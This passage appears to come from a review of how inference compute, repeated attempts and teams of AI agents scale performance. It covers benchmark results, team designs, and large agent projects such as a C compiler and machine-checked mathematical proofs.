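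Roberts and colleagues then trained such models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best model of the usual kind had 455 million weights and could make about two attempts per problem, which gave 27.3% coverage. With the same compute for training and for sampling, a model with 37 million weights, trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per weight, could make 27 attempts and reached 49.9%. Small, heavily trained models did better on all eight tasks. Roberts and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on three of the tasks, and the small models still did better.

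All the models had fewer than a billion weights, and coverage on several tasks was very low. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, coverage rose only from 0.07% to 0.14%. Comparing models by coverage assumes that a verifier can find the correct answer. With flawed tests, a small model that makes many attempts could lose its advantage, because weaker models produce more wrong answers that pass. The smaller model also needs more sequential training updates unless its batches grow in proportion to the data, although each update takes less compute.

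### How training thins the hard tail

Training also changes how much each extra attempt helps. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 17 billion weights and measured coverage on HumanEval. For each training budget, the negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the failure rate when coverage is high, followed a power law in the number of attempts, with a larger exponent for models trained with more compute. A formula fitted to smaller training runs and at most 32 attempts predicted the held-out results with an average relative error of about 8%.

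Halving the failures takes 32 times as many attempts when the exponent is 0.2, but only 5.7 times as many when it is 0.4.

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, offers an explanation based on a simple linear model that he could solve exactly. Some problems are hard because their answers are inherently variable, and others seem hard only because the model has not learned enough. After training on N examples, the failure rate for large k is the sum of two power laws,

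P × k^(−β) + Q × k^(−γ)

where P and Q do not depend on k. The exponent β comes from inherent difficulty and stays fixed. The exponent γ grows as the model's error falls. The term with the smaller exponent shrinks more slowly and eventually dominates, so the observed exponent is the smaller of β and γ. Training raises it until γ passes β, after which further training can still lower the failure rate but no longer makes it fall faster with extra attempts.

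Levi concludes that developers should favour training while the exponent is rising and shift towards more attempts once it levels off. He tested the idea by training a small language model on a larger model's solutions to between 10 and 6,309 GSM8K problems. The exponent rose with the number of examples and then levelled off, as predicted. The levelling off is still a conjecture for large language models, because the theory treats a task's inherent difficulty as fixed, and Levi notes that a stronger model may effectively make the task simpler.

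## Experiments on longer runs and on teams of agents

Instead of making five separate attempts at a problem, a language model can use the same compute to make one attempt five times as long, building on everything it has tried, or five copies of the model can work side by side and share what they find. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared all three approaches using AI agents, which are language models that act in steps and read the result of each action. The agents played games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players get no instructions and must discover each game's rules and goal by trying things. The table shows, for two of the games, how often the agents completed the game when the total number of moves was five times one agent's usual allowance.

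| Use of the moves | Game SB26 | Game LP85 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with five times the usual allowance | 0% | at most 10% |
| Five separate agents, counting the best | about 8% | 0% |
| Five agents that share findings | 15% | 65% |

Sharing did better both times, but Park and colleagues ran this comparison on two games where they knew communication helped. On other tasks, separate attempts or a single agent did better.

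### One long attempt or several short ones

Experiments on reasoning problems have given conflicting results on whether one long attempt beats several short ones. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models on three sets of problems. They compared taking a vote among separate attempts with having each attempt build on the earlier ones, using the same number of tokens for both methods. The sequential method won in 95.6% of the combinations tested.

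*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports the opposite. With 16,000 tokens per question, several separate chains of reasoning gave about 22% more accuracy than a single chain prolonged by telling the model to wait and think more. Prolonging the chain beyond a certain length could even reduce accuracy.

The two experiments lengthened the reasoning in different ways, which may explain why their results conflict. A model revising a finished attempt has something specific to check, while one made to continue after reaching an answer may abandon a correct one. Revision can also fail. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* finds that models often repeat earlier answers, so a longer run may add few new candidates.

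The task also matters. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on carrying out long procedures step by step. With a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights, a vote among short answers was only slightly better than a single one. Written reasoning with the same number of tokens did much better. This fits the theory that written reasoning adds sequential steps but voting among short answers does not.

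In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with more recent models. Dividing a fixed budget among several runs helped most on medical and academic questions that the model answered without tools, and least on tasks such as software engineering, where an agent changes files and later steps depend on those changes. A fresh attempt at such a task has to repeat the early work.

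Runs with equal token counts can also differ in cost and time. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) points out that few earlier comparisons include the cost of choosing among answers, and that most count tokens or operations instead of money. Four chains of 4,000 tokens run in parallel finish in about a quarter of the time of one 16,000-token chain, so a user in a hurry might prefer separate attempts even when a single chain is somewhat more accurate.

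### Larger token budgets

Developers and testers usually stop an agent after a set number of tokens. In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described the effect of raising that limit. AISI measured each model's time horizon on a set of short hacking tasks. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it.

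For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. For another recent model, the same increase lengthened it from about 40 minutes to four hours. Twenty times the tokens gave six or seven times the horizon. If the relation is a power law, its exponent is about 0.6 to 0.65, far above the exponents for a language model's test loss, but two points per model are too few to establish a power law.

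The token limit also affects estimates of progress. Among the best models released over the previous year, horizons grew about 60% faster when AISI allowed 50 million tokens, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. AISI says it had kept the lower limit because models would otherwise succeed so often on its tasks that it could not calculate a horizon.

Much of this gain comes from letting agents finish longer tasks. AISI compared the successful runs that used the fewest tokens on 289 software and hacking tasks and found that tasks which take people longer also take agents more tokens. One of its simulated networks would take an expert about 20 hours to attack, and no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from using more compute on a task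 of the same size. An agent that needs 30 million tokens to carry out a plan cannot finish it with 20 million, so a higher limit can help even if the agent does not search more widely.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested six models on five other benchmarks. The table gives the average gain from raising the usual token limit. The last column gives this gain per tenfold increase in the limit, so that the benchmarks can be compared.

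| Benchmark | Usual limit | Raised limit | Gain, in percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
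| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small because the limit was raised only slightly, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. HealthBench scores barely moved even with 625 times the tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

These scores are closer to coverage than to the accuracy a user would get. Agents could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and on most benchmarks a run counted as a success if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points when the experimenters told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they did not.

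Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. They solved harder tasks and, on every benchmark except HealthBench, solved them more consistently. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, reports less favourable results for long runs. Performance levelled off at some number of tokens for models from every release period. Newer models could use more tokens before levelling off, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. MIRI also estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much compute per task to reach the same performance.

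### Beyond the budgets used in training

Developers train models to reason at length by rewarding them for correct answers to problems. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) asks whether a model can keep improving with more compute per task than it used in training. For example, a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per problem might gain nothing from a longer chain, or it might still be improving at a million tokens. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation.

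A few unusually long training problems could make the training budget look larger than it effectively was. Tillman therefore sets the boundary at N, chosen so that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that each used no more than N. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond it. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the number p for which

performance at compute C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

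where f is the curve fitted to results below N. Suppose a model scores 50% at N and the curve predicts 70% at ten times N. If the model actually scores 60%, the slope is 0.5. A slope of zero means that compute beyond N is wasted.

Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 stopped gaining from more compute at about their training limit, and that AI companies learned to go beyond that limit only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Going beyond it should be easier in maths or hacking, where a model can recognise partial progress. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets is consistent with this account but doesn't test it. Companies rarely publish how much compute each training task used, so outsiders can't tell whether 50 million tokens is above or below N.

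Similarly, a system trained with at most ten agents might or might not work better with a hundred.

### Teams that share one agent's budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design. Prompts and tools stayed the same, and a team had the same total token budget as a single agent, about 4,800 tokens per task on average.

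In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has a lead agent that assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has a lead agent, and the other agents also message each other directly. The table gives averages over all six benchmarks. A turn is one exchange in which an agent reasons and responds.

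| Design | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Teams did no better than single agents overall, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a centralized team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read regulatory filings while others looked at news and business operations. On PlanCraft, which involves making objects in the video game Minecraft, every team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. A team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the materials, which used tokens without saving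 steps.

Communication also leaves less room for reasoning when the budget is fixed. A budget of 4,800 tokens allows about 670 per turn over 7.2 turns, but only about 110 over 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns for n agents as

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, or some 30 tokens per turn. They conclude that teams larger than three or four agents become impractical on a fixed budget.

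Kim and colleagues also report that coordination hurts performance more on tasks with many tools, such as an office-work benchmark with 16, because each agent has too few tokens left to use the tools well. The evidence for this is weak. It comes from a regression, a statistical model of how success varies with features of the task and team, and the number of tools varied only between the six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the result was no longer statistically significant. The coefficient behind the result is also negative, which means that high efficiency helps less as tools are added. Single agents are the most efficient, so taken literally, the coefficient implies that adding tools favours teams. On the 16-tool benchmark, team designs that let agents communicate scored between 1.2% below and 5.6% above a single agent.

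A better-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. In the same regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%, and negative above that. The exact threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above. Still, on two benchmarks the rule of 45% held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because an agent that already succeeds leaves less to gain.

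The most quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary for Google's research blog, presents this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The full paper estimates it from the agents' logs, as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. The independent teams had no vote or verifier, so nothing could stop a mistake from reaching the output.

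Kim and colleagues' statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out combinations, but it predicts actual success rates poorly, explaining about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little.

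### Teams that build on each other's progress

Park and colleagues usually gave each agent in a team a full budget. The agents were identical copies of one model, with no assigned roles and no leader. Each agent had to claim a different approach, post its findings and failures to a shared log, and adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

For ARC-AGI-3, Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because they wanted a model that still had room to improve, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on these games. Over all 25 public games, teams of three completed 4.6% and teams of five completed 8.0%, compared with 1.4% for the best of three separate agents and 2.2% for the best of five. It took 13 separate agents to match a team of three (4.3 times as many) and 33 to match a team of five (6.6 times as many). Those 33 agents used 4.9 times as many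 output tokens as the team of five.

The multiples depend on a few games. Teams of five completed only four games, and two of those account for 6.6 of the 8.0 percentage points. The separate agents completed three, two of them in only one run out of 64 each. If those two runs had failed, all 64 agents together would have completed only one game in 25, or 4%, and would never have matched the team. A few more lucky runs by the separate agents would have made the team's advantage look much smaller. Completion rates also leave out partial progress, where teams of five did better in 18 of the 25 games and worse in seven.

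Teams also did well on problems that took hours or days. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. With the same total agent time, the best of 20 teams of three filled 94.5% of the rectangle on average, compared with 88.3% for the best of 60 single agents. One agent in the best team proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and hardly improved the score. A second agent read the proposal in the log and wrote its own version, which was fast enough to try every orientation. A third extended the rule to count contact with the rectangle's walls. In another test, four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. They got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best agent working alone and 2,461 for the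 best human solution.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task has two stages. One agent would need an hour for the first and nine for the second, and another would need nine and then one. Working separately, each takes ten hours. If they share the result of each stage as soon as one of them has it, they finish in two. In general, with Xᵢⱼ as the time agent i needs for stage j,

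time for separate agents = the smallest, over agents i, of (Xᵢ₁ + Xᵢ₂ + … + Xᵢₘ)

time for a team = (smallest Xᵢ₁) + (smallest Xᵢ₂) + … + (smallest Xᵢₘ)

If sharing results takes no time, a team that shares them never takes longer than the fastest of the same number of agents working separately. For example, if a task has ten stages and each takes an agent an exponentially distributed time with a mean of one hour, a team of five finishes in two hours on average, while the fastest of five separate agents takes about 6.6 hours. With only one stage, both average 12 minutes because there is no intermediate result to share.

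In the model, a team can also lose its advantage. If five agents copy each other so closely that they amount to two independent searches, the average time rises from two hours to five. And if the agents can't tell which intermediate results are good, they can't safely build on them.

### When sharing fails

Both failures may have contributed to the team's result on Terminal-Bench, where the official tests run only after the agents finish and the feedback during a task is incomplete. A single agent completed 52.5% of the tasks, and two communicating agents completed 60.7%. When two agents worked separately, at least one of them completed 62.4%. The comparison is small and slightly unfair to the team, which had to submit one solution while the separate agents had two chances.

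Teams also do poorly on small budgets. On ARC-AGI-3, separate agents outperformed teams until each agent had used about 400,000 output tokens. When Park and colleagues divided one agent's usual allowance of moves among a team of five, the team did worse than a single agent on both games they tested.

That result resolves much of the apparent conflict with Kim and colleagues, who divided one agent's budget among the team in every test. The whole team's budget was 4,800 tokens, about a hundredth of what each of Park's agents used before communication began to help. Kim's tasks may also have offered fewer intermediate results that an agent could check and pass on. Single agents completed less than 1% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, far below the 45% at which teams stopped helping in Kim's experiments.

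The two studies also use different baselines. Kim and colleagues test whether a team beats one agent with the same total budget, while Park and colleagues mostly test whether agents do better when they communicate than when they run separately. No experiment has varied budget, feedback and type of task independently with the same models, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### Private facts and similar agents

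Sharing works only if an agent recognises that what it knows matters and the others act on it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of both. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts, which favoured the right option when combined with the other agents' private facts.

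A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of other Claude models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because they settled on the option that the shared facts supported. None of the groups could check an answer during the discussion, as they could have with a game level.

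Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their first code branch the same name. In Park and colleagues' model, this kind of duplication reduces five searches to two.

On a task that divides easily, communication changed where the agents searched more than how efficiently they searched. Anthropic had a team of 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's flaws were outside the code that the separate agents were told to search. Within that code, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than either alone.

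Larger teams had more trouble when agents had to combine their work. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. With two older models, the share of proposed changes that made it into the final program fell steeply as the team grew, often because the changes conflicted. Two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes, but even its games were bad.

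### Waiting for the slowest agent

A team can save time even when it saves no compute, but only if its work divides evenly. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi K2.5 to manage a swarm, in which a main agent creates subagents and gives them parallel tasks. According to Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Moonshot reports swarms of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6.

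Moonshot used a measure based on the critical path to train the swarm, so that creating more subagents would count as progress only if it shortened the longest chain of steps. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, apply the same idea to agents that research questions on the web. Each time the main agent delegates work, it must wait for the slowest subagent in that batch. If M is the number of steps the main agent takes, then

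total work = M + the steps of all subagents

critical path = M + the steps of the slowest subagent in each batch

and the idealized speedup is the total work divided by the critical path.

Suppose the main agent takes ten steps and sends out one batch of ten subagents. Nine of them take ten steps each, but the last takes 100. The total work is 10 + 90 + 100, or 200 steps, and the critical path is 10 + 100, or 110. Ten subagents therefore give a speedup of only 1.8. The table compares this with two other arrangements.

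| Arrangement | Total work | Critical path | Idealized speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine subagents with 10 steps, one with 100 | 200 | 110 | 1.8 |
| Ten subagents with 19 steps each | 200 | 29 | 6.9 |
| The uneven team plus ten redundant subagents with 10 steps each | 300 | 110 | 2.7 |

Dividing the same work evenly makes the team almost four times as fast. Adding redundant subagents raises the speedup from 1.8 to 2.7 because it increases the total work, but the team finishes no sooner. Wu and colleagues therefore report the critical path, accuracy and total tokens alongside the speedup. The step counts all leave out communication delays and differences in how long steps take.

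Better teamwork can shorten the critical path without any reward for speed. Wu and colleagues trained the main agent and subagents together and rewarded only correct final answers. Their method also judged each subagent's report, so that training would not reinforce a misleading report because the team succeeded or discourage a useful one because the team failed. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the method cut the critical path by 24.5% and raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points compared with giving every agent the same credit. They suggest that more reliable reports save the main agent from repeating searches.

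Measured running times confirm that running more agents at once does not guarantee a faster result. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models managed subagents on eight kinds of task. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The models' weakest skill was combining the subagents' results, a step that can't finish until the last result arrives.

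## Records of large AI systems at work

### Sixteen agents and one kernel

AI companies have used teams of agents on much larger projects than most of these experiments. In early 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Nicholas Carlini, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions for a processor. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions, wrote 140 million tokens and cost just under $20,000. Their compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for three families of processor.

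The agents had no leader and sent each other no messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code, then merged its changes with the other agents'. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to pick another.

This worked well at first. While the compiler was failing many separate tests, each agent could fix a different failure. Once it passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source program to compile.

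Progress stopped when the agents reached the Linux kernel. The kernel has many files but works only if the compiler translates all of them correctly, so the agents all faced a single test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents did not help.

Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler that already builds the kernel correctly. He wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files built with the agents' compiler. If it failed, the program could switch some of those files to GCC and try again to narrow down the fault. Agents with different selections of files could fix different bugs at the same time.

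For example, suppose the new compiler mistranslates 20 files out of 2,000, each because of a different bug that takes an hour to fix. If the kernel always fails at the first bug, fixing them all takes 20 hours, however many agents there are. Now suppose each agent uses the new compiler on only 100 random files. Each agent then gets one bad file on average, and two agents rarely get the same one. An agent can find a single bad file in about seven trials by repeatedly halving the set of suspects. Sixteen agents could fix most of the bugs in a few hours.

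The serial fraction of this stage, as defined in Amdahl's law, was close to one with the first test and much smaller with the second, although the job was the same. The agents had been waiting because of how the first test reported failures. Estimating a serial fraction from a team's current methods may therefore set the ceiling on speedup too low.

Other projects may be harder to divide in this way. Carlini could use GCC because people had already built a good C compiler, but a team making something new has no trusted version to stand in for the unfinished parts. Some pairs of files also worked separately but failed together, and finding them required another technique. Carlini came up with the redesign himself, and he spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback that kept the agents on course.

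More agents might not have improved the final result much. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke existing features. The compiler still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because the code it generates for that stage takes more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults but did not fully succeed, and he concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

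### Agents in OpenAI's research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a much larger use of agents by the company's own research staff. In mid-August 2026, the staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a day. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. In mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

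These numbers measure how much the staff used agents, not what the agents achieved. The number of experiments per active experimenter comes closer to measuring output, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of coding agents, but OpenAI's compute supply had also grown significantly, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

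Ramez Naam, who disagrees with Gwern about AI that designs better AI, has said that tokens rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher only 1.6-fold. OpenAI's written account confirms that both rose but gives neither figure. If Naam's figures are right, experiments grew only as tokens to the power 0.1. But this exponent would not measure the return on tokens in research, because researchers also use agents for work that adds no experiments, such as monitoring runs and solving technical problems.

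People still supplied much of the direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law would predict. If coding and running experiments took 60% of a researcher's time, for example, agents that did this work instantly would make the researcher at most 2.5 times as fast.

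Agents can reduce some of the time people spend waiting for each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

Compute may be another bottleneck. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning with models of that class fell by 59.2%. Work on other models offset about 85% of the drop, so total use hardly changed. This suggests that researchers had other experiments ready to run as soon as processors became free.

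### What the public record shows

Research progress is hard to infer from a company's internal activity. Anthropic reports that its Mythos model led staff to merge eight times as many lines of code, while staff estimated that their productivity rose about fourfold. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, cites both numbers but warns that neither is easy to interpret.

In summer 2026, METR collected data on public discoveries (software flaws, mathematical results and improvements to algorithms) to see whether their pace had changed. Reports of software flaws had accelerated sharply.

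| Software | Flaws disclosed in all of 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, up to the date shown | Number marked as AI discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

The last column may undercount AI's contribution, since finders don't always say what tools they used. More serious flaws generally increased less. Flaws that attackers are known to have used also increased less, although attacks often come months after discovery. Some of the rise may reflect more spending on the search. In April, for example, Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use of one model for finding and fixing flaws.

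Mathematics had probably accelerated too, but METR found this harder to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to a public archive rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but the number of papers does not measure how much mathematicians had discovered.

METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on algorithms. These covered two contests in training neural networks quickly, text compression, two measures of progress on a class of planning problems, the chess program Stockfish, and the exponent for matrix multiplication. Stockfish had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in pace. METR calls the lack of acceleration somewhat puzzling because researchers had reported several AI-made improvements to algorithms. It suggests that AI companies may be keeping their best ones secret.

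How each series counts discoveries may also matter. Every new flaw adds to the total, however minor, so ten agents searching different programs can add ten. An algorithm, by contrast, usually counts only if it beats the best one so far. New records become rarer over time, as they do in any series of independent draws, so even a large increase in attempts may produce few of them.

One of the seven series changed soon afterwards. In October 2026, OpenAI's multiplication method lowered the exponent about 50 times as much as the previous six improvements combined, all of which had been made since 2010.

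### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a training contest with an unusually detailed history, contestants train a small language model to a set test loss as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. METR examined the records from May 2024 to March 2026, when 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The hardware stayed the same, so the 31-fold speedup came from better methods. The average record cut the time by about 4.4%.

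Most of the improvement came from ideas that already existed. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest contributed another factor of 1.6.

Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four to be fairly shallow, though useful. One agent noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a mistake that people had missed for months. Four recent human records chosen at random might look similar, so these cases don't show that agents have less original ideas than people. METR does not know how closely people directed the agents, how many attempts failed or how much compute they used.

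METR then ran agents on the contest itself, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It used this estimate to find each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice only below that budget.

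After more than $10,000 of spending, the horizons were between zero and $3,000. At $2,500 per 1%, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of about 1.2%. METR found no gain when it retimed the final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models' apparent progress came from selecting runs that were fast by chance, much like the lucky copies in the RandOpt experiments. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real but modest improvements.

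Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The agents always had four H100 servers available and probably ran many wasteful tests. METR thinks a more efficient setup would cut costs without dramatically changing the horizons. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and the test does not measure what a person and an agent could do together.

### Large searches with an exact checker

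A proof checker such as Lean lets a large team of agents combine their results safely. Claude relied on this in August 2026 to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents finished in 11 days, although people had expected the work to take years. The agents used Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) and their collaborators. Each unit of work was one theorem in a shared graph of dependencies between theorems.

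In Lean, an agent can use the statement of a theorem before anyone has proved it, so agents can work on later theorems without waiting for proofs of earlier ones. This let the graph divide the work much as GCC had divided the kernel. Of about 30,300 theorems that the agents proved, 29,500 went into the final proof, partly because mathematicians already knew the overall argument. For an open problem, someone must first discover the steps.

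The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow under these equations could develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without bound in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million tokens per agent if the group shared them equally. OpenAI estimated the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

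The search was highly parallel, but OpenAI's staff also steered it. They gave some groups of agents versions of the problem that required a proof that flows stay smooth, and gave others versions that required a counterexample. They also set easier problems, including one about fluids without viscosity, for which nearly 100 agents found a singularity in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to work from. Later they had an AI tool collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received such guidance.

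The agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. The easier problem took about 50 of those hours, so the concentrated effort that followed lasted at most about 38. The two stages had to run in sequence because the second used the result of the first.

Earlier mathematical work had narrowed the search. According to Quanta Magazine, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to build a singularity from an infinite series of well-behaved flows. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth enough to settle the prize problem. The remaining task was to find a series whose combined force was smooth.

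Two other researchers were using AI, including OpenAI's models, on closely related problems at the time. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw the researchers' unpublished work, but it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

OpenAI reports that another of its models, GPT-6 Astra, translated the proof into Lean in the 17 hours after the agents found it. Lean therefore confirmed the answer, but OpenAI does not say that Lean helped the agents choose which ideas to pursue. The agents made those choices using their own judgement, the programs they could run and guidance from staff.

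### Two attempts on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. If the zeros that matter all lie on a particular line, as the conjecture predicts, mathematicians can say very precisely how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. Claude made two attempts at the problem in 2026, and a mathematician guided one much more than the other.

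In August an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas without success, then coordinated about 60 subagents, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. It did not find a proof but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The work took 31 million output tokens, about one four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total.

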